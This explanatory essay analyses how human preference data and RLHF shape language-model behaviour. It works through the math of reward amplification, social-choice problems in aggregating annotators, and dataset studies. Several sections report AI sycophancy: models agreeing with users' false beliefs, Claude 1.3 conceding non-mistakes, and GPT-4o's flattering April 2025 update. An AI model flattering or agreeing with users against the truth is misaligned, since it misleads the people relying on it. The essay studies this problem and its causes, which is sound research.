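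No feedback protocol can show by itself that annotators' scores caused a model's behavior. Suppose that ChatGPT uses fewer emojis next year. The leaked guides establish that OpenAI asked annotators to mark emojis down, and they make it likely that many did. But OpenAI could also have reduced emojis by adding a sentence to the instructions that precede every conversation, by fine-tuning on answers without emojis, or by having another model apply the same guidelines. Only a comparison with a model trained without the annotators' scores could isolate their effect.

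The annotator who sabotaged the training doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. If 80% of conscientious annotators prefer one answer to its rival, that answer wins 77% of comparisons when one annotator in ten chooses at random, and 72% when that one always picks the less popular answer. The preferred answer still wins most comparisons, but under the Bradley-Terry model the deliberate sabotage shrinks the gap between the two rewards from 1.39 to 0.94. These figures apply only if the bad choices are spread evenly over the data. If 20 people supply most of the comparisons, a single saboteur who handles most of the questions on one subject could reverse the result for that subject.

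## What theory says a model keeps from many annotators' choices

An annotator who deliberately picks worse answers narrows the gap between the rewards of two answers. Users see only the model's answers, and how often it gives each one depends on the rewards, on its probabilities before training, and on $\beta$, the size of the penalty for moving away from those probabilities. The RLHF objective has an exact best solution that combines these quantities, so we can calculate how annotators' preferences would affect the model's answers if training worked perfectly.

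### The best solution of the RLHF objective

Take a single prompt. The developer wants to give every possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y)$, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, so as to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. Adding a tiny amount of probability to answer $y$ changes the objective at the rate

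$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right)$$

That probability has to come from another answer. If the rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability between them would improve the objective. At the best solution the rate must therefore be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

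where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Calculating $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer, but it cancels when two answers are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(e^{r(A)-r(B)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

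Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ is the preference odds, the share of choices for A divided by the share for B. So the new odds equal the preference odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the old odds.

### What happens to a small preference

Suppose annotators compare an Amsterdam list organised by neighbourhood with a bare list, and $\beta = 0.1$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this value, among others, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The exponent $1/\beta$ is then 10. If annotators choose the list by neighbourhood 60% of the time, the preference odds are 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. A model that initially gave both lists equally often ends up giving the favoured one about 98% of the time. With a preference of 52.4%, a margin found in research on chatbots' vocabulary, the odds are 1.10, and the model still ends up giving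 the favoured list about 72% of the time.

| Share of choices for the favoured answer | Final share, even start, $\beta = 1$ | Final share, even start, $\beta = 0.1$ | Final share, start at 1 to 100, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 52.4% | 52.4% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a small $\beta$, training amplifies slight preferences, so an answer that a large minority preferred can nearly disappear from the model's outputs. In the 60% case, the other list received 40% of the choices, but the trained model gives it only 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning would preserve a 60 to 40 split, as in Karpathy's "Gropy" example.

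Because of this amplification, sabotage matters most when the other annotators are almost evenly split. Suppose a model starts out giving two answers equally often, and a saboteur makes one in ten of the choices used to train it. If 80% of the other annotators prefer one answer, the saboteur can cut that answer's share of choices to 72%, but the trained model would still give it over 99.9% of the time. If only 52.4% prefer it, the saboteur can leave it with slightly less than half of the choices, which reduces its share of the model's answers from 72% to 24%.

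The result also depends on the starting model. If the favoured list began at odds of 1 to 100, a 60% preference raises its probability only to about 37%, and it would take a preference of about 61% to reach 50%. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability whatever annotators think of it. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of an answer that some people prefer "preference collapse", and they show that it can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and so tends to shrink as the text gets longer. Two whole answers may therefore rarely start out about equally likely, although this is easier to imagine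 for two choices of a single word.

Whether amplification is a fault depends on the question the model is asked. Xiao and colleagues want the model's probabilities to match people's preferences. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Matching people's preferences makes sense for questions of taste, but a developer would rather have the correct answer every time for questions of fact.

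Matching was also hard to achieve. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the model's probabilities match the preferences implied by the reward model. OPT-1.3B then produced text so improbable that it was close to gibberish, because the new term no longer tied it to the starting model's fluent English. A compromise worked better. It kept the old penalty for answers to which the starting model gave low probability. On Llama-2-7B, it cut a measure of the mismatch between the model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, which still left a good deal of mismatch.

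### Where real training departs from the formula

The worked example assumes that the reward model reproduces annotators' choice rates exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that rewards are on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. Real training meets none of these conditions fully.

The value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the solution as dividing $\beta$ by 10. Shifting the rewards to average zero, which Rafailov and colleagues say earlier projects did, does not change the solution.

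Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the best solution. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI does this, which would leave the model somewhere between its starting odds and those in the table. But further training would still move the model toward the same amplified result.

Variety could fall further if the network cannot represent the best solution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts, without giving a figure, that a small $\beta$ tends to drive such a network towards a handful of outputs, because it can still easily learn to produce one high-scoring answer, token by token. The penalty is also approximate in practice, because developers estimate it from sampled text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular estimator that gives the correct size of the penalty on average but a biased direction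 for adjusting the model. If a developer drops the penalty altogether, as the Olmo 3 team did in its reinforcement learning stage, the best solution gives only the answers with the highest reward, so a split of 51 to 49 would become 100 to 0.

### One reward model for people who disagree

A 60% preference for one list could mean that every annotator leans slightly towards it, or that 60 of 100 annotators love it and the other 40 hate it. This makes no difference to the reward model when there are only two answers, but with three or more, the way annotators disagree determines which answer scores highest.

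*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or a passing mood. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average.

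Suppose 100 annotators compare three lists for Amsterdam: one of museums, one of nightclubs, and one that mixes both. Sixty annotators rank the museum list first, the mixed list second, and the nightclub list third. The other 40 rank the mixed list first, the nightclub list second, and the museum list third. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their choices and applying the formula for the best solution with $\beta = 0.1$ and an even start gives the following results.

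| List | Share of choices won | Average | Fitted reward | Share of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 60% against mixed, 60% against nightclubs | 60% | 1.24 | 5% |
| Mixed | 40% against museums, 100% against nightclubs | 70% | 1.55 | 95% |
| Nightclubs | 40% against museums, 0% against mixed | 20% | 0 | almost none |

The trained model nearly always gives the mixed list, although 60% of annotators prefer the museums. The reward model ranks the mixed list first, museums second and nightclubs last, an order that none of the 100 annotators holds. The developer and the model that wrote the candidate answers determine which answers are compared, and that choice can decide the outcome even if no annotator's preferences change. Without the nightclub list, annotators would choose the museum list over the mixed one by 60 to 40, and the trained model would give the museum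 list 98% of the time.

Borda count has some merit here, since nobody ranks the mixed list last. Whether people would be more satisfied with that list on average depends on how strongly they feel, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 point to the distraction. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of choices favour leaving the grant out. If the model starts out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it, then after training with $\beta = 0.1$ it would mention the grant in about one in a million answers.

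The reward model does rank answers by average benefit in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, as they might if the disagreement were only random error. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because low-income users differ from the rest on one particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from such comparisons, however many it has. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, because catering to a small group with very strong views may be dangerous.

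Borda count also lets annotators gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 museum-lovers claimed to like the nightclubs better than the mixed list, the mixed list's average would drop from 70% to 40% and the museums would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training loss a "hidden ballot box" because it combines votes by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences, so annotators gain nothing by lying, but the result depends heavily on who is picked. Paid annotators rarely know which other answers are in the dataset, so strategic voting is probably harder for them than for voters in an election.

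Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators follow, even if the annotators themselves don't differ. A reward model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and its harmlessness comparisons does not receive the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. But the harmlessness-only model did no better than chance on helpfulness. The team then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and used a score near the bottom of that range. One version of this cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The annotators' choices were the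 same, so the improvement came from how the developer combined them.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user" and ask how much real users could lose as a result. In their model, each person's satisfaction with each answer lies between 0 and 1. People choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their satisfaction multiplied by a number $b$ that measures how reliably they pick what they like. (The paper calls this number $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) At $b = 5$, someone fully satisfied with one answer and not at all with the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

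Distortion is the highest average satisfaction that any model could achieve divided by the average that the trained model does achieve, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

At $b = 5$ this is about 2.5, so even the best method could deliver only 40% of the possible satisfaction. The problem is worse when people choose reliably. Someone who nearly always picks the answer they like better reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. Occasional "mistakes" are more common when the two answers are close, so their frequency indicates how strong the preference is.

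Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its worst-case distortion grows at least about as fast as $b$ when the model is free to move away from its starting point, and can grow exponentially when the model must stay close to it. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback does not assign each answer a single reward. It looks for the mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it achieves the lowest worst-case distortion possible for any method. In the Amsterdam example, it would choose the museum list, which beats both alternatives by 60 to 40.

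These bounds describe the worst possible population, and distortion may be lower in real ones. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply whose title describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so the pessimistic reading is disputed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested Nash learning on one simulated comparison per person, derived from people's ratings of four coffees. The group it served worst had an average distortion of 1.28, far below the theory's worst cases. The paper's own method, which gives different groups of users different mixes of answers, reduced this to 1.08, but it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. Four coffees are also a much simpler set of options than everything a chatbot could write.

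### When training makes a model more sycophantic

The formula for two answers extends to two kinds of answer. Suppose a user states a false belief. Some of the model's possible answers agree with it and others correct it. Adding up the probabilities of each kind gives

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. This is the core of the account by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. At the best solution, the model agrees with a false belief more often than before if and only if $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When the penalty is large and training moves the model only slightly, it is enough to check whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

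Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers to annotators' choices between them. Each pair of answers has a log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward precisely when the average of these log-odds is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the pairs and still have the lower average reward. For example, if ten equally likely agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction, annotators might prefer nine of them 60% of the time but the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all choices, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the correction has the higher average reward.

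Strong training can reverse that conclusion. With a very large penalty, say $\beta = 20$, the model in this example would agree slightly less often after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1/m_0$ is about 52, and a model that initially agreed 10% of the time would agree 85% of the time after training. The absurd answer lowers the average reward, but training can drop it and make the other nine more common. So the average reward is a reliable guide only when training is gentle, and the exponential average is the one to check for a heavily trained model.

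To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt with an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

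On most prompts, the reward therefore favoured the correction, and the total effect on a model depends on which prompts it is trained on and how large the differences in reward are. The researchers had also instructed the model to agree or correct, so the answers they scored may not resemble what it would write without that instruction. Still, the experiment supports the idea that annotators' choices can cause sycophancy, with training amplifying a lean towards agreement already in the reward.

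That lean toward agreement could arise because annotators find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, since people tend to believe what they have just written. Anthropic's early annotators worked this way, while InstructGPT's mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts. Comparing the two projects can't settle the conjecture because they differed in too many other ways.

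### The average annotator

Karpathy's phrase "the average data labeler" could mean a typical person or the average of many people's answers, and the two can differ greatly in quality. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways a model that only imitates people could outperform them.

One way a model can be more accurate than its annotators is by averaging out their errors. If 40 annotators independently estimate the walk from the station to the Rijksmuseum, and each is typically 10 minutes out in either direction, the average is typically about 1.6 minutes out. This works only if the model gives the average. A model that gives each answer as often as the annotators did, as in the Gropy example, is as unreliable as an annotator picked at random.

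Amplifying small preferences is an advantage when annotators are right more often than not. If they recognise the correct answer 60% of the time, a model trained on their choices could give it 98% of the time. But if 60% of them share a misconception, the same amplification makes the model wrong far more consistently than they are.

Another way is by combining specialists. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about water will sound like a hydrologist. This supports Karpathy's caveat that companies hire physicians and programmers for the relevant questions. But, as Cunningham observes, fine-tuning on the answers of non-expert annotators may cause a model to lose specialist detail it picked up elsewhere. In his theoretical model, imitation gives worse results once people answer questions outside their expertise.

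A model can also combine what different people know to infer something none of them could. In an example adapted from Cunningham's algebra, rain and rush hour each add a fixed amount to a tram journey. One annotator knows that the journey takes 15 minutes in rain at rush hour and 9 minutes in dry weather at rush hour. Another knows the 15-minute figure and that the journey takes 11 minutes in rain at a quiet time. Neither can work out the time in dry weather at a quiet time, but a model trained on both can. Rain adds 6 minutes and rush hour adds 4, so that journey takes 5 minutes.

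Cunningham's remaining mechanisms are more speculative. A model might bring better expectations to the same data and find, for example, a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed, though in 2023 he knew of no clear example from a language model. Or it might exploit tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, as when they recognise a good poem they could not have written. This mechanism is the closest to RLHF, because a model trained on people's judgements can search for text they would rate highly. Cunningham cites OpenAI's summaries, which people preferred to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but notes that the human writers may not have been aiming at the standard the judges applied.

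He also separates several standards for beating humans. Averaging and specialisation could easily take a model past the typical person, and even past the best single person across a range of questions. Beating whoever is best on each question is much harder and requires one of the other three mechanisms. Karpathy's claim that a model returns roughly what its annotation team would return an hour later therefore sets the ceiling too low, even for pure imitation.

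All of this assumes a correct answer that is independent of what people think. Where human judgement is itself the standard, as Cunningham says it is for the meaning of a sentence, the model has no hidden truth to find by averaging. Deciding how to run a government involves both kinds of question. A model may well predict how much a tax would raise better than its annotators can. But it has no errors to average out in their views on whether the tax is fair, and preference training could turn a modest majority among them into an answer the model gives nearly every time.

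### Working backwards from a finished model

The formula is most useful when the starting odds, the annotators' choices and $\beta$ are known, because it then gives the direction and size of the change that ideal training would make to a model. These inputs can't be uniquely determined from the finished assistant alone.

Suppose an assistant gives the Amsterdam list by neighbourhood 58 times for every time it gives a bare list. With $\beta = 0.1$, this could come from annotators who chose the neighbourhood list 60% of the time and a model that initially gave both lists equally often. It could also come from a 52.4% preference and a model that already favoured that list by 22 to 1, or from no preference and a model that started at 58 to 1. If $\beta$ was 1 and the model initially gave both equally often, more than 98% of choices must have gone to the neighbourhood list. The assistant's answers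 would be identical in all four cases, although the annotators' influence ranges from decisive to none. To tell the cases apart, researchers need the starting model and the record of choices, or an experiment in which they change one and hold the other fixed.

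## What annotators and users reward

Several public datasets record people's choices between answers. They include Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) and votes from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where visitors ask questions and compare two models' answers. Researchers analyze these datasets statistically to find which kinds of answer people tended to choose.

### Reading a coefficient

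An annotator who clicks on the better of two Amsterdam lists usually gives no reason. To look for one, researchers describe how the two answers in each pair differ and then estimate which differences predict the choice. A feature such as "has headings" gets the value +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then fits

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i f_i\Big)$$

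where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its coefficient. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap between two rewards written as a sum of named parts.

Suppose the coefficient for headings is 0.24. If A has headings, B does not, and the answers are otherwise alike, annotators choose A with probability $\sigma(0.24)$, or 56%. Headings multiply the odds of being chosen by $e^{0.24}$, or about 1.27. If annotators would choose A 90% of the time for its other merits, headings raise its odds from 9 to about 11.4 and its probability to 92%, a gain of two percentage points instead of the six gained when the answers are otherwise alike.

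Answers with headings also tend to be longer. If annotators cared only about length, a simple count would still make headings look popular. The regression separates the two effects using pairs of answers that differ in length or headings but not both, so it needs enough of those pairs. It can't adjust for a feature that nobody recorded. If better-informed answers have more headings and nobody measured how well informed they were, the regression will mistake a preference for better information for a preference for headings.

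### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this method to look for a cause of the sycophancy they had found in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the team examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features.

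The regression predicted 71.3% of choices that it had not been fitted on, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, so its 23 features captured nearly everything the reward model could predict. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers also had an advantage, and which quality prevailed depended on the pair of answers.

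Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people and a reward model favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a truthful one that explained the error. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as most plausible. For that group, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. It also scored agreeing answers above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time, but this figure probably reflects higher scores for detail as well.

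The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the team had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates. But the crowd workers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people judge answers to their own prompts more leniently, users who held these beliefs would have chosen the agreeing answers more often.

Agreement is often the right response, such as when a user correctly says that a museum closes on Mondays. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade answers from 0, for a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, for explicit validation. The model also labelled the claim itself as valid, invalid or contested, among other labels. On 99 test items, its yes-or-no judgments of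 whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human experts 92.9% of the time. The team used this grader on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
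| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these small gaps weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. The size of the gaps is a poor argument for this. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and strong training can turn a preference of that size into a near-certainty. Their better argument is that gaps occur where users deserved agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

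But the gap didn't always disappear when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whose voters rewarded agreement most where it was least appropriate. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged the user. As the stakes for the user went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

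These gaps are raw differences, with no adjustment for length or formatting. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, so a more agreeable answer may sometimes have won because a better model wrote it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims, though it looks harmless, can rightly reward agreement and still teach a model to agree in general.

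### Length, formatting and features nobody chose in advance

Sharma and colleagues could only find preferences about the 23 features on their list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) removed that restriction by generating plain-language principles to explain the recorded choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a different approach and found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

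They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content and style of a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features on a short list. Their lists had 32 features for each dataset, with about four in use for any one pair. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model checked the description against 300 other pairs, and they discarded descriptions that didn't fit. They used people's choices only after these steps, in a regression for each feature.

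Every regression controlled for the difference in word count. People's preference for longer answers has been well known since work by Singhal and colleagues in 2023. Without this control, features that only reflect length appear among the results. Movva and colleagues report each effect as the average change in an answer's predicted chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

Formatting had a large effect on which answers people chose. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. Annotators may have good reason to prefer bullet points for a list of ten sights, but the same preference would also reward a model for using them in a condolence letter.

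Community Alignment identifies its annotators by number, so the team could also check whether annotators agreed with each other. They disagreed most about formatting. By the model's estimate, 18% preferred paragraphs, although the group as a whole strongly favoured lists.

The automatically discovered features had about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same choices, measured as the improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features in use, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the rest. So the features reflect some of the reasons people give, but about a third of explanations would match by chance, and the explanations may be inaccurate. The team left out questions with objectively correct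 answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, where correctness could matter much more than style.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and focused on five. The table shows by how many percentage points some features changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

| Dataset | People who chose | Features and effects |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's annotators | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7; uncertainty or deflection, −14; helping with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
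| PRISM | Annotators encouraged to raise contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone, +9; definitive opinions, −8; declining to give opinions on controversial topics, −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | Headings, lists and bold type, +19; refusing a request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Practical steps instead of abstract advice, +17; optimism without criticism, +12; emphasis on sustainability, −34 |
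| Reddit | Users of the forum | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, +10; slang, +7 |

Some features helped an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of being preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but it had the largest negative effect of any feature compared in PRISM. Critical answers that stressed negative consequences did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

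The sharpest conflict is over safety. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters punished refusals more than anything else. Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind this result and found that the refusals were usually appropriate and that the winning answer often contained unsafe content. Developers commonly train on a mix of datasets, and a mix of these two would contain opposite judgements on refusals. How the trained model handles unethical requests could then depend on how many pairs came from each dataset.

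The five groups in the table can't be compared directly, because they answered different questions about different answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values, but they recorded different kinds of preference. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, some of which refused to discuss abortion or religion, so its annotators' choices show what they think of refusals. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended. The developer who generates the answers therefore decides which preferences annotators can express. For example, if both answers in every pair are polite, no amount of data will show whether annotators value politeness.

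### Familiar text

A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators are partly responsible because they prefer text that feels familiar. The paper calls this preference typicality bias and bases the claim on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easy-to-read text to be truer.

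A base model learns which text is common, so the team used the probability it gives an answer as a measure of familiarity. They assumed that the reward has two parts,

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the weight that people give to familiarity. (They also include a noise term.) To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more probable answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 0.57 would mean that an answer whose tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable wins about 64%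 of the time.

However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A correct answer that is clumsy or badly organised is likely to be both less helpful and less probable. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

Putting the two-part reward into the best solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

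If two jokes are equally good, training raises the odds between them to the power $\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. A joke that the starting model produced three times as often as another would then be about 1,600 times as common after training, which would explain the repetition well.

But the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-probabilities per token. For jokes of 20 tokens, we therefore have to divide their estimate by 20. $\gamma$ is then about 1.3, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into only about 4 to 1. The HelpSteer result is decent evidence that raters favour familiar text, but it does not establish that this preference is strong enough to reduce a model to one joke.

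Not every model repeats itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human text they should resemble. A model that does repeat itself may still be able to give other answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers and the probability of each, and in creative writing this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. The method should work whatever made the model repetitive, so its success doesn't show that annotators were the cause.

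### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public datasets contain annotators' choices, but outsiders rarely know which datasets a company used in training. Companies' accounts of training that went wrong help fill this gap. The best known concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of excessive praise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that Engadget quoted in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

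On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing "too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training techniques and system prompts, and let more users test models before release.

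According to OpenAI's longer follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 0.5 points higher on the thumbs reward. The honest answer is half a point ahead if the two rewards have equal weight, but half a point behind if the thumbs reward counts three times as much. OpenAI chose the weights, and changing them can reverse the model's behaviour even if no user changes their mind.

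Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy and no test before release measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

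The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI lists thumbs up and thumbs down among the measures it uses in such tests, so the company was partly testing the update on the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to raise. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this kind of circularity in 2019. The testers' unease was useful partly because it came from a source other than user ratings.

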